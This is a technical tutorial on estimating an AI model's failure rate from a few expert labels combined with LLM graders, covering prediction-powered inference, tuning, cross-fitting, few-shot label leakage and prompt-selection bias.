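The first term is tiny when *N* is in the thousands, so the standard errors below omit it. For Grader H, *y* − *f* is −1 on 10 answers and 0 on 50, which gives a standard error of 4.8 points. With the 60 labels alone, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 60) = 5.9 points.

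But PPI can also make the estimate less precise. Grader A disagreed with the pharmacist in both directions, and its differences from the labels vary more than the labels do. Plain PPI with Grader A therefore has a standard error of 5.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the labels alone.

The remedy is to multiply the grader's scores by a factor λ. The tuned version, often called PPI++, is

mean of *y* + λ × (mean of *f* on unlabelled answers − mean of *f* on labelled answers).

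With λ = 0, the team ignores the grader, and with λ = 1 it gets plain PPI. Any fixed λ gives the right answer on average because the two means in the bracket have the same expected value. The variance is lowest at

λ = Cov(*y*, *f*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)),

where it equals

(Var(*y*)/*n*) × (1 − ρ² *N*/(*n* + *N*)),

and ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the expert's. Grader H has a correlation of 0.6, so the standard error falls from 5.9 to about 5.9 × √(1 − 0.36) = 4.7 points. The 60 labels now do the work of about 94.

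For Grader A, the best λ is 0.43, the difference between the share of true failures among the answers it failed (50%) and the share among those it passed (7%). Tuned PPI therefore counts each "fail" from Grader A as half a failure and each "pass" as 7% of one. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that directly replaces the grader's verdicts with these shares, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that the two approaches are equivalent in large samples when scores are pass-or-fail.

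All these methods can be written in the same form. Grader A failed 32% of the unlabelled answers but only 30% of the labelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample had slightly too few failures. Each method multiplies this two-point gap by a different number and adds the result to the pharmacist's 20%:

| | Multiplier | Estimated failure rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 20.0% | 5.2 points |
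| Tuned PPI | 0.43 | 20.9% | 4.5 points |
| Plain PPI | 1 | 22.0% | 5.6 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.78 | 23.6% | 9.2 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the labels only to measure the grader's error rates and ignores the 20% failure rate in a random sample. It makes more sense when no such rate is available, for example when the labels come from another assistant's answers.

### Why correlation matters and agreement doesn't

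The variance formula depends on the grader only through its correlation with the expert, so a constant bias doesn't make the estimate less precise. Suppose a grader scores every answer one point below the expert on a five-point scale. The two never agree, so kappa is zero or below, but their correlation is 1. The correction is one point on every labelled answer, so it has no uncertainty, and the estimate is as precise as if the expert had scored all 5,000 answers.

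Cowen-Breen and colleagues found a milder version of this when they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether solutions to maths problems contained an error, and recorded its verdict after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning raised the verdicts' correlation with the true labels, which made them more useful for PPI, although it didn't generally make them less biased.

A grader with high agreement, on the other hand, can be useless for PPI, even if it has no bias. Dorner and colleagues prove this for any agreement rate from 50% up to just below 100%. For example, if 5% of answers fail and a grader fails a random 5%, it agrees with the expert on 90.5% of answers and gives the right average. But its grades have zero correlation with the expert's, so the best λ is zero. The team can't rely on the grader's average either, because it would need the expert labels to check it.

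A negative correlation is fine, since λ can be negative. A grader with zero overall correlation can still carry useful information if its scores rise with the expert's on some answers and fall on others. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct an example where a prediction rises with the true value in one half of the data and falls with it in the other. Tuned PPI gains nothing from this prediction, but using it in only one half reduces the variance by up to 16%, depending on how noisy the labels are. A team could do something similar by using a grader only on topics where it is reliable, but 60 labels would rarely be enough to identify those topics.

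Chen, Guo and Li (2026) turn the formula into a planning rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. When unlabelled answers are plentiful, a grader reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about ρ² (equivalently *R*², the share of the variation in expert labels that its scores explain). Suppose a team wants an 80% chance of detecting that an assistant with a true pass rate of 70% misses its target of 80%. The team needs about 165 labels without a grader and about 107 with a grader whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the expert labels.

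Chen and colleagues also show how to calculate the correlation from sensitivity, specificity and the failure rate. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it gives:

| Answers that truly fail | Correlation | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 64% |
| 20% | 0.73 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.62 | 39% |
| 5% | 0.50 | 25% |
| 1% | 0.26 | 7% |

So the same grader saves fewer labels as the assistant improves.

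Comparing two assistants requires a different correlation. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, studied comparisons between machine translation systems. When both systems translate the same texts, the relevant correlation is between the human score differences and the grader's score differences. Its square is roughly the share of human labels that the grader saves. Gao and colleagues average this over all pairs of systems and propose using the result to choose graders. A grader can do well at scoring one system but badly at comparing two, for instance if its scores mostly reflect how hard each text is, because difficulty affects both systems and drops out of the difference.

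### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many expert labels a grader can save when it is no better than the model it grades. Their theorem applies when both the expert and the grader give pass-or-fail scores. If the grader agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the model passes, then ρ² is at most 0.5. Even an unlimited number of grader verdicts then helps no more than doubling the number of expert labels.

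An example with 100 answers shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the assistant fails five of them and the grader also makes five errors. At best, all five errors are false alarms. The grader then flags 10 answers, including every failure, but only half of the flagged answers truly fail. About half of the original uncertainty remains because the grader's verdicts don't distinguish the failures from the false alarms. In this case ρ² is 0.47, so each expert label is as informative as 1.9 labels would be without the grader. If one of the five errors were a missed failure instead, ρ² would fall to 0.37.

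The limit applies to every unbiased method that uses only the scores and draws its labels at random. Grader A just meets the condition, because it errs on 20% of answers, the same share that the first assistant fails. In practice, each expert label combined with grader A's scores is equivalent to only 1.3 labels used alone, well below the limit.

The condition fails if grading is much easier than the task itself, or if a strong model grades a weak one. Dorner and colleagues give a more general ceiling: if a grader makes ε times as many errors as the assistant, where ε is at most 1, each expert label can be worth at most 2/ε labels. A grader that makes half as many errors could therefore make each label worth up to four. Sampling more labels from some groups than others may also help, but in their tests stratified PPI rarely beat ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two for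 the strongest models.

They also measured the possible savings with real models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they replaced the answer key with answers from GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model or Llama 3 70B. The factor stayed below two, often well below, except when these graders scored the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, it came close to two for some models but never reached it.

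When Llama 3.1 405B gave a probability for each MMLU answer instead of a bare verdict, the factor rose for every model tested. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which is about five points less accurate than the grader, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are old models, but the theorem applies to any grader. Its conditions are likely to hold when a company tests its newest model, unless checking answers is easier than producing them.

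### Several graders

With *k* graders, each gets its own λ:

mean of *y* + Σ λ*ⱼ* × (mean of grader *j* on unlabelled answers − its mean on labelled answers).

The best values are essentially the coefficients from a regression of the expert labels on all the graders' scores, and ρ² in the variance formula becomes the *R*² of that regression.

Cowen-Breen and colleagues, whose paper came out in March 2026, added the cost of running the graders. Their method, MultiPPI, decides how many answers each combination of graders should score and what weights to use, so as to minimise the variance within a budget. They tested it with 250 labelled items on three tasks, repeating each test 500,000 times:

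- On Chatbot Arena, they estimated how often people prefer Claude 2.1 to GPT-4, using Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash as graders. PPI with Pro alone was never the best choice, because its correlation with human votes was no higher than Flash's and it cost more.
- On the maths solutions, the graders were the four lengths of reasoning. With a large enough budget, MultiPPI used a medium length on many items to correct the average of a longer one.
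- On biographies of 524 computer scientists, up to three copies of a small model debated whether each biography agreed with known facts. The reference labels here came from a majority of five verdicts by a stronger model, not from people.

At every budget, MultiPPI had a lower error than any single-grader version or using all the graders on every item. In the third task, its 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time at large budgets, and this small shortfall disappeared with 1,000 labels. The test doesn't show what would happen with 60 labels. The team in the running example has already run all five graders on every item, so it only needs the weights.

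Fitting those weights has a price. Tuned PPI is a form of an older statistical technique called control variates, and a classical result gives the cost when scores follow a normal distribution. Estimating *k* weights from *n* labels multiplies the variance by

(*n* − 2) / (*n* − *k* − 2).

| Labels | 1 grader | 3 graders | 5 graders | 7 graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.33 |
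| 60 | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.14 |
| 250 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

With seven graders and 30 labels, the variance is a third higher than the formula for known weights gives. The graders would have to explain 25% of the variation in the expert's labels for the corrected score to be as precise as the average of those labels alone. Pass-or-fail verdicts aren't normally distributed, so the one-third increase is only approximate.

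Whether extra graders are worth this price depends on how much they repeat one another. Suppose the second assistant has five graders, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the pharmacist. These are the standard errors in points with 60 labels, including the cost of fitting:

| | Graders correlate at 0.5 | Graders correlate at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Five graders, five fitted weights | 3.9 | 4.8 |
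| Average of five graders, one fitted weight | 3.8 | 4.7 |

Using all five graders helps a lot if they are fairly different, but fitting five weights gives no benefit if they are near-copies. Averaging the graders first and then fitting a single λ is slightly better in both columns, though the example favours this method because all the graders are equally good. Averaging first is a sensible default for a team with 60 labels.

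In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose the graders separately for each item. Their method also sends an item to the expert more often when the graders' prediction is likely to be far off, and uses inverse-probability weights to keep the average unbiased. It needs an initial set of fully labelled items to learn which graders to choose and when to ask the expert. Brawand and colleagues don't count these items towards the budget, but a team with only 60 labels would have to.

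### Fitting and correcting on the same labels

PPI assumes the team fixes the grader before looking at the labels. If the team fits the scores to the labels and then measures the correction on the same labels, the fitted scores match chance features of those labels. The differences between expert and grader then look smaller than they would on new answers, and the confidence interval is too narrow. Using labelled answers as few-shot examples in a grader's prompt creates the same problem.

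Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, measured this in simulations with 10,000 repetitions. They didn't fit grader weights. They fitted a flexible curve that predicts the outcome from one known variable, and they used two different true curves. The table shows coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contained the true average:

| | Same labels for both | Cross-fitting |
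|---|---|---|
| First curve, 50 labels of 500 items | 57.9% | 91.7% |
| First curve, 200 labels of 2,000 items | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Second curve, 50 labels of 500 items | 41.8% | 91.3% |
| Second curve, 200 labels of 2,000 items | 78.6% | 93.4% |

When the prediction rule was fixed in advance, coverage stayed close to 95% even if the rule was poor.

Cross-fitting keeps each label out of the model that scores its own item:

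1. Divide the labelled answers into five folds.
2. For each fold, fit the weights or curve on the other four and use it to score the answers in that fold.
3. Compute the expert-minus-grader differences from these scores.
4. Score the unlabelled answers with the average of the five fitted models, or with one model fitted on all the labels.
5. Add the two averages, as in ordinary PPI.

Every label still contributes to both the fitting and the correction. Lee and Kim also tested a method that fits the model once and widens the interval to allow for how closely the model can follow the labels. Its coverage was similar, at 94.2% for the first curve with 200 labels. But the amount of widening has to be worked out for each type of model, whereas cross-fitting works for almost any.

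Neither remedy makes a badly fitted model useful. For the second curve with 50 labels, the cross-fitted interval accurately reflected the uncertainty, but the typical error was 0.51, compared with 0.23 using the labels alone.

Five weights are much less flexible than Lee and Kim's curves, so reusing the labels should do less harm. Under the same normal assumptions as the cost factor, intervals that ignore the reuse have about 92% coverage with five weights fitted on 60 labels, and about 85% with seven weights fitted on 30.

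### Intervals from very small samples

Even with a fixed grader, the usual interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) can be too narrow when there are few labels. Suppose a grader and the pharmacist agree on all 60 answers, and the grader fails 20% of the rest. Every difference is zero, so the correction seems to have no uncertainty, and the interval is 20% ± 1.1 points. But 60 agreements out of 60 are compatible with a disagreement rate of nearly 5%. If those disagreements all went the same way, the true failure rate could be about 15% or 25%.

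Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for comparing two systems when samples are too small for the normal approximation. The classical version repeatedly swaps the two systems' scores on random items to see how large a difference chance alone would produce, and they extend it to include the grader's scores. The test assumes that the score differences are spread symmetrically around their average, which often isn't true of pass-or-fail data.

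Tuning λ on a few dozen labels can also make intervals too narrow. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, found this for every method they tried, and found that fixing λ at 1 improved coverage. Setting λ to 1 would be a poor choice for Grader A, though, because plain PPI does worse than the labels alone. For this grader, any λ between 0.3 and 0.6 gives a standard error within about 0.1 points of the best. The team could therefore avoid tuning λ on the new labels by taking it from an earlier evaluation or setting it to 0.5 in advance.

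Emmenegger and colleagues mainly wanted to borrow information from related tasks. They tested whether AI models give different answers to the same election question when the user mentions a race or political party. They made 72 such comparisons, each with 186 questions. A total of 5,760 people labelled 40 pairs of answers per comparison, with five ratings per pair. The method fits a rising curve to the labels from the other 71 comparisons to convert the grader's scores into human ones. It then applies PPI using only the labels from the comparison of interest, so a misleading curve makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

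In a test where GPT-5 mini supplied the reference labels and GPT-4o mini was the grader, this method had the lowest error and the narrowest intervals. It also gave the narrowest intervals with the human ratings, but the coverage of those intervals is unknown because people rated only some of the pairs.

Emmenegger and colleagues prove that stretching or shifting the grader's scores can't improve on a well-chosen λ, because it doesn't change their correlation with the expert's. Only a curved conversion helps. But it can't help a single pass-or-fail grader, because the verdict has just two values and a straight line can convert two values into any other two. A curve could help if graders gave scores from 1 to 10, or if the team used the number of "fail" votes from its five graders.

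None of these intervals account for labels that are missing for reasons related to the grade. If the pharmacist skips answers that are slow to check, and those fail more often, the labelled answers no longer represent the rest. Tigre and Souto (2026) simulated this problem in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, using a method closely related to PPI to combine AI predictions with human survey responses. When people's chance of responding depended on their answer, the 95% intervals contained the true value at most 0.2% of the time.

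## Using labelled examples in the graders' prompts

A team can also put some of the expert's labelled answers into the graders' prompts. These few-shot examples help when a standard is easier to show than to describe. The pharmacist might fail any answer that gives a child's dose without asking the child's weight, and an instruction to "check doses carefully" may not convey that rule.

Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* recommends collecting 30 to 50 expert labels, adding a few to the grader's prompt, and then comparing the grader with the experts on the labelled dataset. It doesn't tell readers to leave the prompt examples out of that comparison, but the grader can match the experts on those examples by copying the verdicts from its prompt.

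### When the answer is already in the prompt

Suppose the team puts 20 of the 60 labelled answers into Grader A's prompt, and the grader's accuracy on new answers stays at 80%. If it copies the pharmacist's 20 verdicts from the prompt and gets 32 of the other 40 answers right, it matches the pharmacist on 52 of 60.

| | On new answers | On the 60 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0.63 |
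| Log-odds weight | 1.39 | 1.87 |
| Excess in the reported failure rate | 10 points | 6.7 points |

The last row is the bias that PPI should subtract. The grader and the pharmacist never differ on the answers copied into the prompt, so a third of the differences are zero and PPI understates the bias by a third. If Grader A fails 30% of the unlabelled answers, the corrected failure rate is 23.3% instead of 20%. The 95% interval is also too narrow and contains the true rate only about 89% of the time. This coverage falls further with more labels if the same share goes into the prompt. With 600 labels, 200 of them in the prompt, it would be about 38%.

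Copying can also change which graders win a vote. With correct weights, the grader with 90% accuracy outvotes the two with 70%. If all three copy 20 of the 60 verdicts from examples in their prompts, they appear to be 93%, 80% and 80% accurate. Their weights become 2.64, 1.39 and 1.39, so the two weaker graders outvote the first when they agree. The ranking can also change if only some graders have examples. A 75% accurate grader with 20 examples would score 83% and appear better than an 80% accurate grader without any.

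These figures assume that the grader copies every time. *Z-ICL* (2022) found that when the prompt included an example identical to the test item, language models gave that example's label in most cases, even when it was wrong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that copying was imperfect when the prompt contained one copy of the test item, but perfect when it contained four. If Grader A copied only half of the 20 verdicts and judged the rest as usual, its measured accuracy would be 83%. Both papers tested much older models, so a team should check its own graders by comparing their accuracy on the examples with their accuracy on the other labelled answers.

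### Other answers from the same source

Leaving the 20 examples out of the score removes the effect of direct copying, but some of the remaining answers may come from the same conversations as the examples. Suppose the 60 answers come from 12 conversations, and labels within a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. Two answers from the same conversation then have the same label 84% of the time, so a grader that only copied the label of an example from the same conversation would score 84%. On new conversations, where it could only copy the label of an unrelated example, it would score 68%.

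It is sometimes fair to give a grader labelled examples related to the item it is grading. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025), the prompt contains other students' graded answers to the same question, which a teacher can supply for every question. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gave graders people's judgments of other responses to the same prompt, and the graders' agreement with carefully checked labels rose. That result applies only to new responses to prompts that people have already annotated.

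The earlier rule of splitting by source still applies when new items will come from new sources. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) had up to 100 answers to each instruction, so it grouped them by instruction before splitting them into training and validation sets.

### The leaks in 21 recorded consultations

In August 2026, Modenesi and colleagues described how such leaks arose in their study of 21 recordings from 19 patients, about six hours in total. In the recordings, families and surgeons discussed operations for children with neuromuscular scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. Coders marked 12 behaviours, such as explaining a risk or asking about a family's preferences. An AI grader given no examples reached an average kappa of 0.14 with the coders' labels. A small classifier trained on the labels reached 0.23, and a stacking model that combined the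 two reached 0.24.

They also tried a four-shot configuration. A fixed rule chose four labelled examples for each prompt, starting with rare topics. When they checked the whole process, they found three ways for labels to leak:

- **Sibling recordings:** Two patients had two recordings each. Splitting the data by recording could put one in the training data and the other in the test.
- **Examples from a sibling:** Excluding only the recording under test still allowed examples from the same patient's other recording. This happened for 3 of the 21 recordings, or three of the four that had a sibling.
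- **Stored grader outputs:** In 3 of the 19 outer folds, which each held out one patient, the held-out patient's labels had influenced the data used to fit the stacking model.

The leak through stored outputs is hard to spot because each prompt looks clean on its own. With two of the patients, it works like this:

1. The researchers run the four-shot grader once on every recording and store its outputs. When it grades Patient 2, the prompt leaves out Patient 2's own examples, but it includes an example from Patient 1 with the coders' label.
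2. They then hold out Patient 1 for testing and fit the stacking model on the other 18 patients, including Patient 2.
3. The stacking model takes the stored outputs as input. Patient 1's label helped to produce the outputs for Patient 2, so it also affects how much weight the stacking model gives the grader.
4. They test the stacking model on Patient 1, whose labels have already influenced it.

The prompt used to grade Patient 1 contains none of Patient 1's labels, so checking that prompt would not reveal the leak. The stored outputs are valid for measuring the grader alone, because no patient was graded using their own labels. They are a problem only when another model is trained on them. The leak affected three folds because only three patients supplied examples for other patients' prompts.

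Modenesi and colleagues excluded the affected four-shot results from their main findings. They did not estimate the size of each leak because the leaks interact and the affected versions produce different predictions. The leak through stored outputs may well be small, since a few examples can change only some of the grader's outputs and the stacking model learns only a few weights from those outputs. But a team that stores its graders' verdicts to save money and later cross-fits the weights would have the same leak.

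### Retrieving similar examples for each answer

Some systems keep a store of labelled items and add the most similar ones to the prompt each time they grade an answer. If a team tests such a system on the stored items, each item's closest match is itself. The grader could then copy all 60 verdicts instead of 20, and its measured accuracy could approach 100%.

Databricks' *MemAlign* describes a system that retrieves five examples and turns expert feedback into general guidelines. The system's accuracy often exceeded 90% on items already in its store, while programs that automatically rewrite prompts often levelled off between 70% and 90%. It beat these programs on new items for one of five criteria and roughly tied with them on the rest, so most of its apparent lead came from testing on stored items.

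A proper test rebuilds the store without the items being tested. Nosov, Martinović and colleagues did this in *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, with four folds of 50 expert-graded notebooks. The average error, on a three-point scale, fell by 74% to 89% for three of nine aspects of quality. For the handling of missing data, it fell from 0.474 to 0.053, which is consistent with a total error of nine points across 19 notebooks falling to one. When they removed the retrieved examples and kept only the guidelines, the improvement on missing data disappeared.

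These results are promising, but the published intervals are probably too narrow. Each bootstrap sample seems to have contained 100 notebooks drawn from only 50, which would shrink the intervals by a factor of about 1.4. The notebooks also need to be independent. If two notebooks for the same dataset fell into different folds, one could still reveal the expected grade for the other.

Retrieval can also make grading worse. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), retrieving similar graded essays as examples often pulled the grader's scores towards those of the latest examples. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed essay worked better.

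### Choosing the prompt by its agreement with the labels

A prompt can be fitted to the labels without containing any of them. If the team rewrites its instructions, checks agreement on the 60 answers and keeps the best version, that version's score has the same selection bias as the score of a grader chosen for its high agreement on those answers. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (2026) refined two grader prompts until agreement was high, then reported kappas of 0.88 and 0.81, each on 30 annotated examples. If those examples also guided the refinement, the high kappas partly reflect the decision to stop once agreement was high.

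The most direct evidence comes from *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), in which graders scored how faithfully generated sentences matched a set of facts. The researchers tuned a prompt on 540 labelled outputs, using DeepSeek V4 Pro as the grader, and then labelled another 108. DeepSeek's weighted kappa fell from 0.56 on the tuning labels to 0.35 on the new ones. With the same prompt, kappa fell by no more than about 0.02 for any of four other grader settings. Chance may explain part of DeepSeek's fall, but the new items weren't generally harder, since the other four settings had higher exact-match rates on them. The prompt was probably overfitted to DeepSeek's behaviour on the tuning items.

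With fewer labels, a team can't tell whether a prompt is good or scored well by chance. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tested prompts for checking whether a source supports a claim. Two versions each got 16 of 24 development items right, but their accuracy differed by more than eight points on 120 new items.

Research on prompt optimisation gives more measurements, although most of it concerns models that answer questions or classify text, not graders. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had small models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better. With 16 items for choosing between versions, the final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 new items. The gap was 1 to 5 points with 256 items. With 64 items, close to the team's 60, it averaged about 7 points, roughly as much as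 copying 20 of the 60 labels would add.

The bias can be large even when there is little left to improve. Hu and Tang also ran GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, from a prompt that was already good. With 16 validation items, the reported gains on two tasks were 25 points, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) found a smaller gap across 17 rewritten prompts. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on the validation items and 5.2 points on new ones. The gap was larger for some prompts. On a test of whether a statement is hearsay, one prompt's accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 validation items, but only from 71% to 73% on 49 new items.

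In a separate hearsay experiment, they also tested the effect of giving the optimiser the test items as feedback. Rewriting the prompt without access to the 64 test items raised the number correct from 44 to 47, while rewriting it with that feedback raised the number to 61. This was a single run, but the difference is too large to ignore.

Rewriting a prompt can also make it worse. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA optimised on 30 examples scored 34.0%, compared with 62.4% for the original prompt. A team should therefore include its original prompt in the final comparison.

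### Keeping the examples and the measurements apart

The safest method is to set some labelled answers aside as examples and never use them for measurement. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) did this with up to three examples for each language and grading criterion, all from questions outside the evaluation. This leaves fewer answers for measurement. If the team sets aside 20 of its 60 answers, the standard error of an 80% accuracy rises from 5.2 points to 6.3. Setting aside eight raises it to 5.5.

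Choosing these examples by verdict can distort the apparent failure rate. Failures are often the most instructive, so the team might pick six of the 12 failures and two passes. Only six of the remaining 52 answers would then be failures, giving a failure rate of 11.5% instead of 20%. The team can avoid this by drawing the examples at random from the 60 or taking them from an earlier batch of answers. The mix of verdicts can also affect the grader. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that the verdicts attached to few-shot examples bias the grader's own verdicts in a particular direction. The team should therefore measure a grader's error rates again whenever it changes the examples.

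Examples written by hand use none of the 60 labels. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) includes a rubric with a short sample response for each score. The goal "Prepare for the tutorial" gets zero for being too vague, while one that names the day and the number of articles to read gets full marks. But writing examples takes expert time, and invented answers may be clearer than real ones. The examples can also leak labels if the writer paraphrases answers from the calibration set, so the pharmacist should write them before seeing those 60 answers.

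Rebuilding the prompts inside each fold lets the team use every label both as an example and for measurement. With five folds, the grader marks each group of 12 answers using examples from the other 48. Measuring one grader's accuracy this way takes no extra calls, since each answer still gets one verdict. Stacking takes more calls because, for each outer fold, the team must also regrade the 48 training answers with prompts that contain no labels from that fold. This raises the total from 60 calls per grader to 300. With 19 outer folds, Modenesi and colleagues would have needed about 144,000 calls instead of 7,566.

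Cross-fitted PPI also takes many calls if each grader marks the unlabelled answers with all five versions of its prompt. Five graders marking 4,940 answers would need about 124,000 calls instead of 25,000.

Rebuilding the prompt for each fold also means testing five prompts instead of one. If the team then puts all its examples into a final prompt, it will not have tested that exact prompt. The fold results show how well the method of building prompts works on average, but the final set of examples could be better or worse than the others. The team could instead keep the five tested prompts and take a majority vote, at five times the running cost.

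Cross-validation can't correct for a prompt that somebody wrote after reading all 60 labels. Fang and colleagues explain that a grader with a fixed prompt gives the same verdict on an item whichever fold it is in, so nested cross-validation helps less than it does for a model retrained for each fold. An automatic optimiser could start the prompt again inside each fold, but a person can't forget the other labels. Fang and colleagues recommend using separate labels to develop prompts, compare them and report the result. *AutoRefine* (2026), which calibrates graders of computer code, follows this pattern. It rewrites the prompt using 125 to 127 labelled code changes, chooses the final version on a second set and tests it on a third.

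### When labels are worth more in the prompt

Examples are most useful when the graders all make the same mistake and the expert can explain it. If all five graders pass an answer that the pharmacist would fail, no set of positive weights can change the result, but adding an example to their prompts might. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, no vote among the prompts, however weighted, could beat the best prompt on the 120 new items, because that prompt got right every item that any of the others did.

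Nosov and colleagues found significant gains only on aspects where the grader and the experts had initially disagreed widely. Examples can also help when there are very few labels, whereas estimating a weight takes dozens. Databricks reports visible improvement with 2 to 10 examples. With five or fewer examples, written explanations helped slightly more than labels alone.

Labelled examples don't help every grader. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) gave four small models five annotated examples per criterion and tested them on 44 cases. Agreement rose by 11.8, 8.3 and 5.1 points for three of the models and fell by 0.2 for the fourth, which gained 44 points on one criterion and lost 30 on another. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), average agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86 with 20 labelled examples, but the check used only 10 samples,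 so a gain this small could easily be chance.

Labels may do more good outside the prompt when a grader can do the task but uses the scale differently from the expert. Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) found this in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, which tested three models from 2024 on 29 tasks. Adding one example for each possible label to the prompt changed average agreement by only +0.8%, +1.1% and −1.4%. A table that translated each of the grader's labels into a human one, usually fitted to 100 labelled items, raised agreement by an average of 142%.

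That average is misleading because a few tasks started with almost no agreement. On one medical task, the models said "non-serious" where a nurse said "not medical", and translating the label raised agreement from 5–11% to as much as 80%. For Claude 3 Sonnet, two such tasks account for almost 90% of the average improvement, and the median gain was about five percentage points. On LLMBar's paired answers, translation changed nothing. It would probably do little for the team's pass-or-fail graders either, since it can only keep their verdicts, reverse them or give every answer the same verdict.

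None of these studies used the same few dozen labels both as examples and to set a panel's weights, so the best way to divide labels between the two uses is uncertain. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) considers a related choice between using labels to train a model and to correct the average of its outputs. Each additional label helps less in either use, so the paper argues for doing some of both.

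The team could reasonably start by asking the pharmacist to explain the graders' errors on about eight randomly chosen answers. If several errors have the same cause, the team can use those answers as examples and test on the other 52 whether they help. If the errors have no common cause, more examples are unlikely to help, and the remaining labels are better used to correct the average or, if the graders clearly differ in quality, to set weights.

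## Dividing the labels and checking the finished panel

Each label used to write a prompt, choose a grader or set a weight leaves one fewer to test whether the panel works. With 60 labels, a team has to skip most of these steps. Even a team with 1,000, which can do nearly all of them, has to hold some labels back until the panel is finished.

### Three budgets

The splits below suit a team whose answers fail about 20% of the time. They are rules of thumb based on standard errors, and no study has compared them. The last two rows assume a panel with 88% accuracy and 80% sensitivity.

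| | 60 labels | 200 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors and supplying prompt examples | 8 | 20 | 100 |
| Choosing graders and fitting weights | 0 | 80 | 500 |
| Measuring the panel and correcting the average | 52 | 100 | 400, in two batches |
| Standard error of accuracy | 4.5 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 points |
| Standard error of sensitivity | 12 points | 9 points | 4.5 points |

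The same labels can serve both to measure a panel's accuracy and to correct its average score, because neither task changes the panel. A set of 60 labels therefore does not have to be split into 12 for each of five tasks.

The medicine team uses eight random answers to improve its graders' prompts, as suggested earlier, and doesn't fit weights. The finished panel is a plain majority vote of the five graders, which the team fixes before comparing it with the other 52 labels:

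| | Expert: fail | Expert: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Panel: fail** | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| **Panel: pass** | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| **Total** | 10 | 42 | 52 |

The panel's accuracy is 88% (Wilson interval 77% to 95%), its sensitivity is 80% (49% to 94%) and its specificity is 90% (78% to 96%). Suppose the panel fails 26% of the 4,940 unlabelled answers. It failed 23.1% of the labelled ones, and the pharmacist failed 19.2% of them. With λ set to 0.5 in advance, the corrected failure rate is 19.2 + 0.5 × (26 − 23.1) = 20.7%. Its standard error is 4.2 points, compared with 5.5 points using the 52 labels alone. The team can therefore report that about one answer in five fails, with an interval from about 12% to 29%, but it can't rank the five graders or give results for separate topics.

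If the team isn't sure that its rewritten prompt is better, it can compare the old and new versions on the 52 labels, though picking the winner this way tends to slightly overstate its accuracy. When two equally good versions disagree on a tenth of answers, the overstatement averages about 1.7 points.

The unlabelled answers can also help the team decide whether it needs a panel at all. If Grader A and the majority vote give different verdicts on 3% of answers, the vote can't be more than three points more accurate than Grader A, and running one grader may be good enough. The labels can justify replacing the vote with a single grader only if that grader is right on nearly every answer where the two differ. If there are seven such answers, a grader no better than the vote has less than a 1% chance of being right on all seven, but with five graders the chance that at least one of them does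 so is up to 4%.

With 200 labels, equal weights are still the default, but the team can test one alternative, shrunken log-odds weights. If five graders all had 80% accuracy and independent errors, the standard deviation of their measured accuracies on the 80 labels for choosing and fitting would be about 4.5 points. It would exceed 7 points only about one time in 20, so a larger spread is a reason to fit the weights. The Dawid-Skene model is still a poor use of effort. Zhu and colleagues tested a panel that estimated its graders' error rates from their agreement with one another and then used 300 labels to calibrate the result. Its error on LLMBar was 0.238, compared with 0.183 for methods that learned the weights from the labels.

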